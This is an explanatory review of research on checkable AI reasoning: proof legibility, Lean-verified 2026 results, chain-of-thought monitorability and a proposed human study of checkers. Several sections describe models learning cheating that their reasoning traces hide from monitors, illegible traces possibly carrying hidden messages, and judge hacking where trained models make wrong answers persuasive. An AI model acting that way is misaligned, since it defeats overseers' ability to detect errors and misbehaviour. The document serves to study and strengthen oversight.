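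Emmons and colleagues also acknowledge that what counts as a necessary step depends on what the rater can work out for itself, so a very capable rater may give full marks to a trace with a gap that a person couldn't fill. They suggest using the scores as an early warning of changes in a model's reasoning, and advise developers not to train on them.

### Which steps mattered to the model

A reader could judge every answer correctly and still be wrong about how the model reached it. Du and colleagues measured the importance of a step by restarting the model 50 times from before the step and 50 times from after it. The step's importance is

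A = Q − V,

where V is the chance of reaching the model's original final answer before the step and Q is the chance after it. They counted a step as consequential if they could be confident that it had changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. In one small model's solutions to mathematics problems, only 1.8% of steps qualified.

They then asked other language models to find these steps by reading the text. Models without special training did badly. Models trained for the task did much better, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked as most important, 55–60% were consequential in wrong solutions, compared with 8–16% in right ones. The result for wrong solutions may overstate the models' ability, because a wrong answer often appeared suddenly at the end and a model could score well by pointing to the final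 line.

People also struggled to identify which earlier sentence a step in a model's reasoning depended on. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 university graduates a sentence from a model's reasoning about a school problem, along with four earlier sentences. Participants had to say which of the four, when removed, made the model write something different at that point. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

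One of the sample questions suggests why. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and participants had to choose the earlier sentence that best explained why the model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. A sensible reader would choose the sentence that gives the distance. The correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, because without it the model wrote about what it should find first instead. Levy and colleagues' participants were bad at predicting how the model's wording would change, but that doesn't mean they would have missed a mistake in the arithmetic.

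Du and colleagues draw a similar distinction with the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. If the model is strong enough to reach the right answer from any point in its working, a step that evaluates part of the expression has an importance of zero, even though the derivation depends on it. Someone explaining the model's behaviour could reasonably skip that step, but someone checking the answer could not.

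## What frontier systems show so far

The strongest AI models now write proofs that take experts weeks to understand. Checking these proofs is much harder than checking school arithmetic, as contractors did for Kirchner and colleagues, and is closer to what people will face when they have to check models more capable than themselves.

Frontier systems provide only observational evidence. Companies have published little about how they trained these models, and nobody has a comparison model that went through the same training without a verifier, so the evidence cannot establish whether checkability training made a model's reasoning clearer or less clear. It can still show whether people tend to understand the reasoning that a verifier approves, and whether models still write down the reasoning that people want to check.

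### Proofs written for a learned grader

Among strong systems with a published method, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) comes close to checkability training. Rewarding only the final answer is of little use for proofs, where the argument itself matters, so DeepSeek trained a language model to grade whole proofs. The training alternates between improving this grader and using its grades to improve the model that writes the proofs. A learned grader can report faults that aren't there, which would teach the writer to avoid things that weren't wrong. DeepSeek therefore added "meta-verification", a check on the grader's criticisms, which removed most of the false ones. The writer also learned to find and fix problems in its proof before submitting it.

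The resulting model did well on competition mathematics. A high mark means that a proof is correct and complete enough for a specialist, but it doesn't show how long the specialist needed to check it or whether a less expert reader could have followed it.

This training may not favour weaker readers. Kirchner and colleagues kept their verifier much smaller than the prover, and the prover's solutions were hard to read when the two were the same size. DeepSeek's model both writes and grades proofs, and as the proofs get harder, DeepSeek gives the grader more computing power so that it can label them without human annotation. From then on, little keeps the grader's standards in line with what people can follow. However, this grader judges the argument, so it should mark down a proof in which two mistakes cancel out, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' labels would have counted that proof as correct.

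### What a formal check leaves to the reader

The proof checker Lean applies the same rules to number theory as to school arithmetic, so its checks are as reliable on a new subject as on an old one. Lean is a sound verifier, so if a claim is stated in its language and the proof passes, the claim is correct. Several famous proofs from 2026 passed Lean's checks, and they show how much work is still left for a human reader.

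One of them settled a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made about quantum computers. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, explains it with a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most *d* switches adds a fixed amount to the reading, positive or negative, when all the switches in the group are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. PSI's example has four switches, each with a value *x* of 0 or 1:

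reading = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The *influence* of a switch is the squared change in the reading when someone flips it, averaged over all settings. Flipping the fourth switch always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping the first changes the reading by 0.2, but only when the second is on, so its influence is 0.02. The second also has an influence of 0.02, and the third 0.01. The conjecture is that, however many switches there are, at least one has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where *v* is the variance of the reading. If this is true, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

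PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who trusts Lean can believe the theorem without reading the proof, but they still have to read the statement that Lean checked. This theorem is hard to prove because its bound must hold "however many switches there are". It is easy to show that among *n* switches, at least one has an influence of 4*v*/*n* or more, because the influences always add up to at least 4*v*. (In the example, *v* is 0.0725, so 4*v* is 0.29, and the influences add up to 0.30.) If the formal statement had let the bound shrink as the number of switches grew, Lean would have accepted a proof of this easy fact under the name of a famous conjecture, and only a person who read the statement would have noticed.

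A formal proof and the paper that accompanies it can also differ. In late October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether *n* yes-or-no choices can be made so that every condition on a list holds, where any one of three choices can satisfy each condition. The hypothesis said that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time. OpenAI's algorithm is faster than that for every such *c* once *n* is large enough. But the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Both bounds refute the hypothesis, but a reader who wanted to confirm the exact speed in the paper would still have to check the paper.

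What is hard for people also differs from what is hard for formal checkers. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), using a classic proof about computers that make random choices. Claude could put the clever part, a probability argument, into Lean without much difficulty. The trouble came from showing that a computer that can quickly evaluate one short formula can also quickly evaluate a simple combination of several such formulas. Fortnow had thought this too obvious to mention when he wrote up the proof in 2025, but proving it in Lean for an idealised computer is very complicated. The same difficulty seemed to explain why one of OpenAI's major results had no Lean proof, until OpenAI posted one shortly after Fortnow drafted his post. The obstacle is therefore the amount of work, which models are getting better at handling, but the extra pages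 of detail don't help a human reader.

The extreme case is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a statement about functions that describe how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove it in November, and that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person looking at one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 20 months to get through it, and would learn very little from doing so about why the theorem is true.

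### Experts reading the proofs

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture gives the sharpest contrast between a proof being approved and people understanding it. The conjecture is that, for systems of simple equations in which some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies even 1% is, in a precise sense, as hard as the hardest puzzles of this kind. OpenAI released a proof with a Lean certificate on October 6, 2026, among 372 mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the next day, reports that Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for most of her career, found OpenAI's paper "impossible to read" without help from an AI. The paper invoked earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply, and many of its citations were irrelevant. She asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra what one central component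 was supposed to guarantee, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

About three weeks later she gave two talks on the proof. By then, again with Astra's help, she had studied it with several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. In her summary of a further talk, reproduced in Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), she offers other specialists a "mental map" of the argument. She describes the main innovation as a new variant of a well-known code and identifies a couple of ingredients that could be useful elsewhere.

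So the proof had passed the strictest checker available, and one of the people best equipped to read it still found it nearly unreadable. However, the paper and the Lean code are separate texts, and the paper's faults sound like those of careless writing. Formal approval did not cause these faults, but it could not prevent them either, because Lean checks only the code.

The Aaronson-Ambainis proof had a smoother reception. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford studied it before the announcement, and their account, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* by Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), appeared a day after PSI's. They were unusually well prepared because they had proved a special case of the conjecture only that August. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because it had a Lean certificate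 and because experts, among whom he no longer counted himself, had gone over it and understood it.

Even for those readers, working through the proof was a research task, and they too had help from AI models. Such help is fairly safe when a certificate exists, because if Astra or Claude explains a step badly, the reader is confused about the argument but the theorem is still true. Without a certificate, the reader would rely on a model's explanation to judge a model's proof, and the studies of persuasive explanations suggest how that could mislead the reader.

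### What people added by rewriting

Blanc and colleagues arranged the proof in four main steps and connected each step to existing work. Their technical overview is about 15 pages long and the detailed proofs about 9. Much of the overview is discussion that formal checking doesn't require, such as how one lemma relates to an older result, or a simple proof of an easier version. They also chose not to work out the best constants, so their version proves a weaker result than the original. When the variance is fixed, PSI's version guarantees a switch with an influence of roughly 1/d⁶, while theirs guarantees a smaller influence, also a power of 1/d.

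OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis followed the same pattern. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that put simplicity ahead of the best bound. Fortnow, who had not verified OpenAI's proof himself, recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) presented a further simplification.

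This looks like a legibility tax, but a milder one than in Kirchner and colleagues' work, where the prover got more problems wrong. Here the mathematicians accepted a somewhat weaker theorem, and readers who need the stronger version still have the original. Kim and Lee's separate translator is similar, except that it had to keep the solver's answer exactly. A translator allowed to prove something slightly weaker might be able to write a clearer proof.

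A clearer proof can also lead to new results. O'Donnell's paper mentions Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the new algorithm also gives a faster way to simulate a much broader class of computations. A reader with only the certificate would know that the hypothesis is false but have no method to reuse.

Anthropic posted its own refutation of the hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on a site that labels papers by how much of them people understand. The entry lists the text as mainly AI-generated, with a formal version in Lean and "some parts" understood by people. This is an honest way to publish such a proof because it separates formal checking from human understanding, which readers easily confuse.

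These cases don't show whether models could have written the clearer versions themselves. People did the rewriting with help from models, and nobody has reported how much each contributed. The companies may also have spent little effort on the prose, since they wanted to establish the results. The cases do show that the strongest systems so far can write a proof in a new subject that passes the verifier but needs weeks of expert work before people can follow it.

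### Illegible traces before coherent answers

Those proofs are solutions written for somebody else, but models write reasoning traces for their own use, and a monitor may not be able to read them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that a monitor that reads the trace can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than one that sees only actions and outputs. That advantage depends on the trace being readable to the monitor.

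*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models. The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and the Qwen model QwQ often drifted into nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters, but their final responses were coherent. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible. Larger models tended to produce less legible reasoning than smaller ones trained the same way, and all the models' reasoning became harder to read as the questions got harder.

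The strange passages may help the models reach correct answers. When Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the models continue from there, accuracy fell by 53%. But the cut also left the models with less reasoning, and removing the same amount of ordinary English might have lowered accuracy too. Jose discusses several explanations for the passages, including hidden messages, leftover words that no longer serve a purpose, and accidents of training, but does not settle on one.

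Emmons and colleagues, by contrast, used an AI rater and found R1's traces almost perfectly legible. But they used different questions and rated only traces where R1 had answered correctly, which leaves out many of the hardest questions. If traces become less legible as questions get harder, both results could be correct. In that case, a legibility score from moderately hard questions would be weak evidence of legibility on hard ones, where a reader most needs the trace.

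If the final response contains a complete argument, a reader can still use it to check whether the answer is right. The garbled passage is a bigger problem for a reader looking for signs of bad intent, because the coherent response may not reveal that passage's purpose.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) uses two proxies for monitorability. *No-CoT capability* is how much a model can do without a written chain of thought (CoT), and *CoT controllability* is how far it can steer the content or style of its own trace. Higher values of either are worse for monitoring, because the model needs to write down less of its reasoning or can shape what it writes.

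The study ties the first to pretraining, and in particular to perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i).

A model that always gives the right next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight words. If it gives the right word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Pretraining aims only to lower this number, and OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity could do more without writing anything down. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead raise controllability.

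Both measures are imperfect, as OpenAI acknowledges, because a model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that could disguise its reasoning may never do so. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning traces as they become more capable. In March, it had described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last.

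Others report similar trends. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects evidence that perplexity and capability without chain of thought are strongly correlated, and asks all leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

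Any kind of checkability training can change how a model writes its reasoning, but it cannot reveal reasoning the model no longer writes down. A strong enough model can answer 45 to the problem about Shawna's father without showing any working. A reward for clear solutions could get it to write out the two multiplications for a checker, but those lines may not describe how it got the answer. Without a reasoning trace, a model can still produce solutions that people can check, but they cannot monitor its reasoning through text.

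### Whether to train the trace

In their 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues described readable traces as an opportunity that developers could easily destroy. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the same argument, Korbak (2025) says monitoring works at present because models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and struggle to keep information out of the trace even when told to. OpenAI's two measures track how far each of these conditions still holds. Korbak lists optimisation pressure, the effect of rewarding a trace for how it looks, among the threats to monitoring.

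An example with invented numbers shows why that is dangerous. Suppose a model gets 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 1 point if a monitor detects cheating in its trace. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 points on average. Cheating always passes, so it earns 1 − 1 = 0 points if the trace reveals it and 1 point if not. Training will favour cheating that the trace doesn't reveal, and the monitor will stop detecting cheating even though the model still cheats.

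In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that the company rewards outcomes and tries not to grade the model's reasoning trace, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. This is partly why OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model from users, since pressure to make them presentable would have affected the reasoning itself. However, the company accidentally graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability afterwards, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

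The opposing view is that leaving traces alone will not keep them readable, so developers should train for monitorability. Anwar and colleagues argue that their reward for informative traces avoids the usual problem because it uses no labels and no monitor. In the example above, a trace that hides the cheating would earn less than one that reveals it, because it would not help to predict the cheating program. The reward improved monitorability in models whose traces earlier training had made less informative. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers in models whose traces had not been degraded.

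That is a good answer to the claim that all training on traces must backfire, but a weaker one to the worry about frontier models, because a much more capable model might find it easier to invent the private codes that their penalty discourages. A separate translator, as Kirchner and colleagues proposed, would avoid the conflict in principle, since developers could leave the trace untrained. But the trace is becoming harder to separate from the model's other output. Pachocki writes that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those exchanges.

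### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, the news site The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a technique called *recurrent depth*. Such a model can run its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more of its thinking without writing. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, gathered the reactions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Some critics object to even small steps in this direction because they think that once one company gives up some monitorability for performance, its competitors will do the same.

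Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring traces and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that the model uses recurrence. Depth limits how many dependent steps a model can take between one written word and the next. If a problem needs a chain of 1,000 such steps, a model that can take 100 at a time must write something at least 10 times, and a model with twice the depth must do so at least 5 times. By this reasoning, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on long problems, so calling it a model that thinks in private goes too far.

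The figure doesn't account for how much a model can do in each step. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a better-trained model of the same depth can do more before it has to write anything. Pachocki makes the same point in his essay, published a few days later, giving improved pretraining as one reason OpenAI can rely less and less on traces. He also says models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. He still considers monitoring traces critical for studying Astra and related models, and hopes to supplement it with monitors that have direct access to the network's internal activity.

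Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki was also an author of the 2025 paper with Korbak. That paper asked developers to measure and report monitorability, and under the European Union's code of practice they file such a report with its AI Office. The report would be more useful than a ratio of depths, particularly if it gave Astra's no-CoT capability with and without the recurrence. OpenAI's November finding that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace supports the critics' account of how the harm would occur, but outsiders can't determine from it how much of that harm occurred in Astra.

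## What a fair test would need

No published experiment varies the training method, the subject and the checker together. Kirchner and colleagues replaced the machine checker with people but kept the school problems. Anwar and colleagues changed the problems but used only machine checkers. A fair test would run every combination of training method, subject and checker. If people then misjudged a prover's solutions in a new subject, researchers could tell whether the cause was the subject, the human checker, or only the combination of the two.

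One workable version would look like this:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| The prover's training | Correct answers only; checkability training on school mathematics; checkability training on mathematics and code |
| The task | New school problems; harder mathematics; contract law |
| The checker | The training verifier; models from other families; people |

That makes 27 combinations, nine of which need people. For each task and checker, the benefit of checkability training is how much better the checker tells right solutions from wrong ones when the model was trained for checkability than when it was trained only on answers. For each kind of checker, the researchers would compare the benefit on school problems with the benefit on contract law.

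Contract law is a good choice because its exam questions have accepted answers, but the arguments for those answers are ordinary prose that no program can check. Most people also know too little contract law to answer the questions without the argument. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Before getting any help, they answered 55% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

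### What to keep out of training

The test must cover a subject that was left out of the checkability training entirely, such as law. If that training includes some contract questions, a test on other contract questions shows only that the prover can handle new questions of a kind it trained on. The experimenters need the right answers to score the test, but they must not train the prover or its verifier on them, or use the legal test scores to decide when to stop training or which version of the prover to test. Pretraining will have included plenty of law, so lawyers should write new questions whose answers the model cannot have memorised.

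A fair test should label whether each argument is valid as well as whether the answer is right. Otherwise a right answer with an invalid argument, which Puduppully and colleagues found to be common on hard problems, would count as a correct solution. Their problem generator could supply the harder mathematics, since a program can check every line. Harder mathematics is a separate condition because a legal question may be both new in subject and more difficult, and either could cause a poor result.

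The machine checkers should include models from at least two families that played no part in training, because a result from a single family could be very misleading. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school problems to satisfy frozen AI judges. With judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, false acceptance rose by 37% of the largest possible rise for a Qwen judge, 67% for a Llama judge and 85% for an OLMo judge. A precedent for using new tasks and an outside judge is *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), which tested a research agent on topics absent from its tuning, then had another company's model re-score 12 of the tasks. The gain was 0.129 by that model's scores and 0.069 by the original judge's, so the improvement was not limited to one family of judges.

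The checkers should be new to the prover's style and should see the solutions in random order, unlike those in the 2024 pilot. The strictest design gives each person only one item, so nobody can carry a lesson from one item to the next. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used this design in a study of 507 judgements. It is expensive because every judgement needs another recruit.

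### Mistakes written to persuade

A model's ordinary mistakes are an easy test for a checker, as Wang's figures show. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 16% of the smallest model's wrong answers. After the model had trained to satisfy it, the judge accepted 47%. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose from 27% to 86%. The judges stayed the same, so the increases came from changes in the wrong answers. In one wrong answer that the larger judge accepted, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The solution correctly gets 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

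People are vulnerable to this kind of training too, as Wen and colleagues found with stand-ins for human approval.

The test needs persuasive wrong answers from the new subject. A prover that learned to mislead people about arithmetic may be bad at misleading them about contracts. Readers would then accept few wrong answers because the attack was weak, not because the explanations were good or the readers were careful. The experimenters should copy each prover they are testing and train the copy to write convincing wrong answers to a separate set of contract questions. Using a copy keeps the right and wrong solutions similar in style. Because the copy is part of the test and not the system being tested, it may use the answer key. Its reward could be based on the verdicts of several AI judges and of people who take no part in the final study.

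A fair test would need more than one judge, because an attacker trained against one weak judge might not fool people. In Wang's study, wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while those that fooled the larger Qwen judges partly fooled it.

Each attacker should get the same amount of training, and the experimenters should sample its solutions at several points along the way. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tracked how well an AI judge's verdicts matched the truth during training, and suggests that the speed of decline may matter more than the level. Suppose people accept 10% of one prover's wrong solutions at the start and 50% after 2,000 steps of attack, while another prover goes from 15% to 22%. A test with only ordinary mistakes would favour the first prover, even though people accept far more of its wrong solutions after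 the attack.

Most users will never encounter such an attack, so the study should also include ordinary mistakes. The experimenters should report results for attacks and mistakes separately, because a combined average would depend on how many of each they included.

### The comparisons

If people judge the checkability-trained prover's solutions well, there are several explanations besides the training. Each needs its own comparison.

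| What people see instead | The explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Solutions from an answer-only model of equal accuracy | A less accurate model writes in a simpler way |
| Answer-only solutions of equal length | People had time to finish reading |
| Answer-only solutions that an ordinary model has rewritten | Any tidy rewriting helps as much |
| The answer without reasoning | People worked out the answer themselves |

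To match accuracy, the experimenters can save many versions of the answer-only model and choose the one that does as well as the prover on a separate set of contract questions. They would use the answer key only to pick this control. Such a control can help show whether a judge's reward is holding a model back. In Wang's study, the larger of the two small models gained 5.4 points in accuracy when Wang rewarded it for correct answers instead of a judge's approval, so the judge's reward had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller model made no detectable gain with either reward, so its lack of progress was not evidence about the judge.

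A fair test also needs to control for solution length, because Anwar and colleagues found that rewarding a model just for writing more could do nearly as well as their method. In this test, longer solutions may instead do worse, because they are harder to check under a time limit. The experimenters could ask the answer-only model for solutions of a set length, or compare only pairs of solutions of similar length.

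In practice, the rewriting control is the hardest comparison for checkability training to beat, because it needs no training against a verifier. An ordinary model would receive the answer-only solution and be asked to set it out clearly without changing the answer or dropping a step. If people judge the result just as well, there is little reason to do checkability training. Kim and Lee's trained translator, trained on mathematics and then applied to law, could be a further comparison. A rewriter may fix or introduce mistakes, so the lawyers would have to label its solutions again.

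Showing people only the answer measures how well they do without an explanation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes a similar comparison for AI judges. Whatever people see should be a fixed text. Recchia and colleagues let participants converse with a model that had previously answered a quarter of the questions wrongly. Participants got one of those questions right in 72 conversations, but in 20 of these the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, so there was no mistake to catch.

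### What to measure

The basic outcomes are the share of wrong solutions that people accept and the share of correct ones that they reject. Both are necessary, and so is a measure that combines them. Suppose people accept 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones from the answer-only model. From the checkability-trained prover, they accept 97% and 40%. The measure of discernment introduced at the start, which works with rejections, gives

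d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 for the answer-only model, and

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.03) = 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13 for the trained prover.

People are no better at telling right from wrong, but they let through twice as many wrong solutions. What changed is their *criterion*, the amount of evidence they need before they reject something. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formula, which here is

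c = −½ × [z(share of wrong solutions rejected) + z(share of correct solutions rejected)].

People's bias toward accepting solutions rises from 0.22 to 0.81. Someone who looked only at correct solutions would report this as an improvement in accuracy from 90% to 97%.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because it depends on how many solutions are wrong. If half are wrong, accuracy in this example falls from 85% to 78.5%. If only one in twenty is wrong, it rises from 89.5% to about 95%, although people accept correct and wrong solutions at the same rates as in the first case. Experimenters should also compare people's accuracy with the accuracy they would get by accepting every solution. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, people who had consulted the model were right 71% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always agreed with it.

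Explanations can also make a checker too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models rejected nearly all the bad recommendations with or without a trace. But one model's rejection rate for good recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the traces described more checking. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that counts only the errors people catch gives better scores to more suspicious checkers.

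Both measures cannot be calculated when somebody rejects every wrong solution, because z(1) is infinite. The standard remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of wrong solutions rejected and 1 to the total number of wrong solutions. A person who rejects 10 out of 10 then has a rejection rate of 10.5/11, or 95.5%, which gives a z of 1.69.

The test should also require people to point to the error. Someone could correctly reject OpenAI's misleading answer about Shawna's father because it looks too short, without noticing that 5 times 9 is not 36. Chen and colleagues checked for this, and 98% of their models' correct rejections named the requirement that the recommendation broke. Scoring is harder with people and long arguments. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some users examined a model's plan, some its key assumptions, and others the places where it repeated itself. A bad assumption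 at the start may produce a visibly false sentence much later, so the lawyers should agree beforehand on every location that counts as correct.

A fair test would need to measure checkers' time and confidence separately from their accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The average time should cover all verdicts, because an average over only the correct ones leaves out people who were quickly persuaded of something false.

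### How many judgements

Suppose people judge 80% of one prover's solutions correctly and 75% of another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

independent judgements. Judgements by the same person are not independent, since some people are more careful than others. If each person gives 50 judgements and any two of them have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement grows by a factor of

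1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45,

to about 3,760 judgements, or 76 people per condition.

Measuring false acceptance takes more judgements because only those of wrong solutions count. Distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 25% again takes 1,090 independent judgements per condition, but all must be of wrong solutions. If half of each person's 50 solutions are wrong, the correction for repeated judgements by the same person is a factor of 2.2, so each condition needs about 4,800 judgements in total.

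Testing for carry-over would be more expensive still, because it means measuring an *interaction*, a difference between two differences. Here, the question is whether training helps less on contract law than on school problems. The comparison involves four averages instead of two, each with its own chance error, so detecting a 5-point interaction takes about twice as many judgements per cell. For overall accuracy, that is roughly 7,500 in each of four cells, or 30,000 judgements from 600 people. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours. Recchia and colleagues paid about £17 an hour, and at that rate wages would come to a little over £40,000. That is easily affordable for an AI company but too expensive for many university groups.

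Carro and colleagues also planned their sample to detect an interaction, but with only 20 people per cell. They assumed a medium-sized effect by the conventions of psychology, which here is far larger than 5 points.

The test could be smaller if each person judged solutions from both provers, because a careless person would then lower both averages equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. In the best case, this reduces the 3,760 to about 1,040. The drawback is that people see several styles, and practice with one may change how they judge another.

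AI judges could also give most of the verdicts, with people judging a random sample to correct for the AI judges' errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) has a reporting checklist for such mixed studies, which includes how well the AI and human verdicts agree in each condition. This matters because training may widen the gap between the two. AI verdicts alone would not be enough. In the study by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate between two AI systems raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but most of the AI judges did not improve by a comparable amount, and some got worse. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

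More judgements cannot make up for too few questions or training runs. If 600 people all judge the same 20 solutions, the result is precise only for those 20. Results also vary by chance between training runs. Wang trained the same model against the same judge four times. The judge reached a set level of false acceptance after 51, 88 and 90 steps in three runs, and had not reached it after 150 in the fourth. Each kind of prover therefore needs several runs, and the analysis has to allow for differences among people, questions and runs. Recchia and colleagues planned such an analysis for people and questions, but some of their statistical models failed to produce usable estimates. Testing the analysis on simulated data would reveal that problem before anyone pays the participants.

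### Disputed choices

Time limits are easy to overlook. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that read images and text. Forty-nine gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. A short limit puts people at a disadvantage, as checking a much stronger model would, and keeps the study cheap. But giving people 45 seconds with a contract dispute mostly tests their reading speed, and people who check important work take longer. The experimenters could assign people at random to 2 or 20 minutes. If the benefit of training disappears at 20 minutes, the training saved people time but did not help them catch anything they wouldn't have caught with more time.

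Lay checkers are useful because they cannot simply solve the problem themselves, and everyone will be in that position if models surpass the experts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people recruited online answered 38.3% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 68.2% for GPT-5-mini. But a layperson may accept a clear argument that rests on a nonexistent rule, and no style of writing can prevent that. Experts are the people who would sign off on a contract, though their verdicts partly reflect what they already know. Law students who have not yet studied contracts may be the best compromise because they know the vocabulary, and the answer-only condition would show whether they know enough to judge the answer without the reasoning.

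Whether checkers should have AI help is harder to settle. Specialists used AI help to understand this year's famous proofs, so a test without it is somewhat artificial. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court cases in which the defendant had not responded sometimes followed bad advice from an AI assistant. But they caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad.

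Xu and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They gave people an AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, to questions on which the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. But the gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and only 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. The second figure matters more for checking, because a checker needs to catch the AI's mistakes. An assistant can also hide the effect of the prover's training, because it may explain an illegible solution so well that the training no longer matters. A fair test should therefore make AI help a separate condition, use an assistant from a model family that took no part in training, and have the assistant judge the solutions alone as well.

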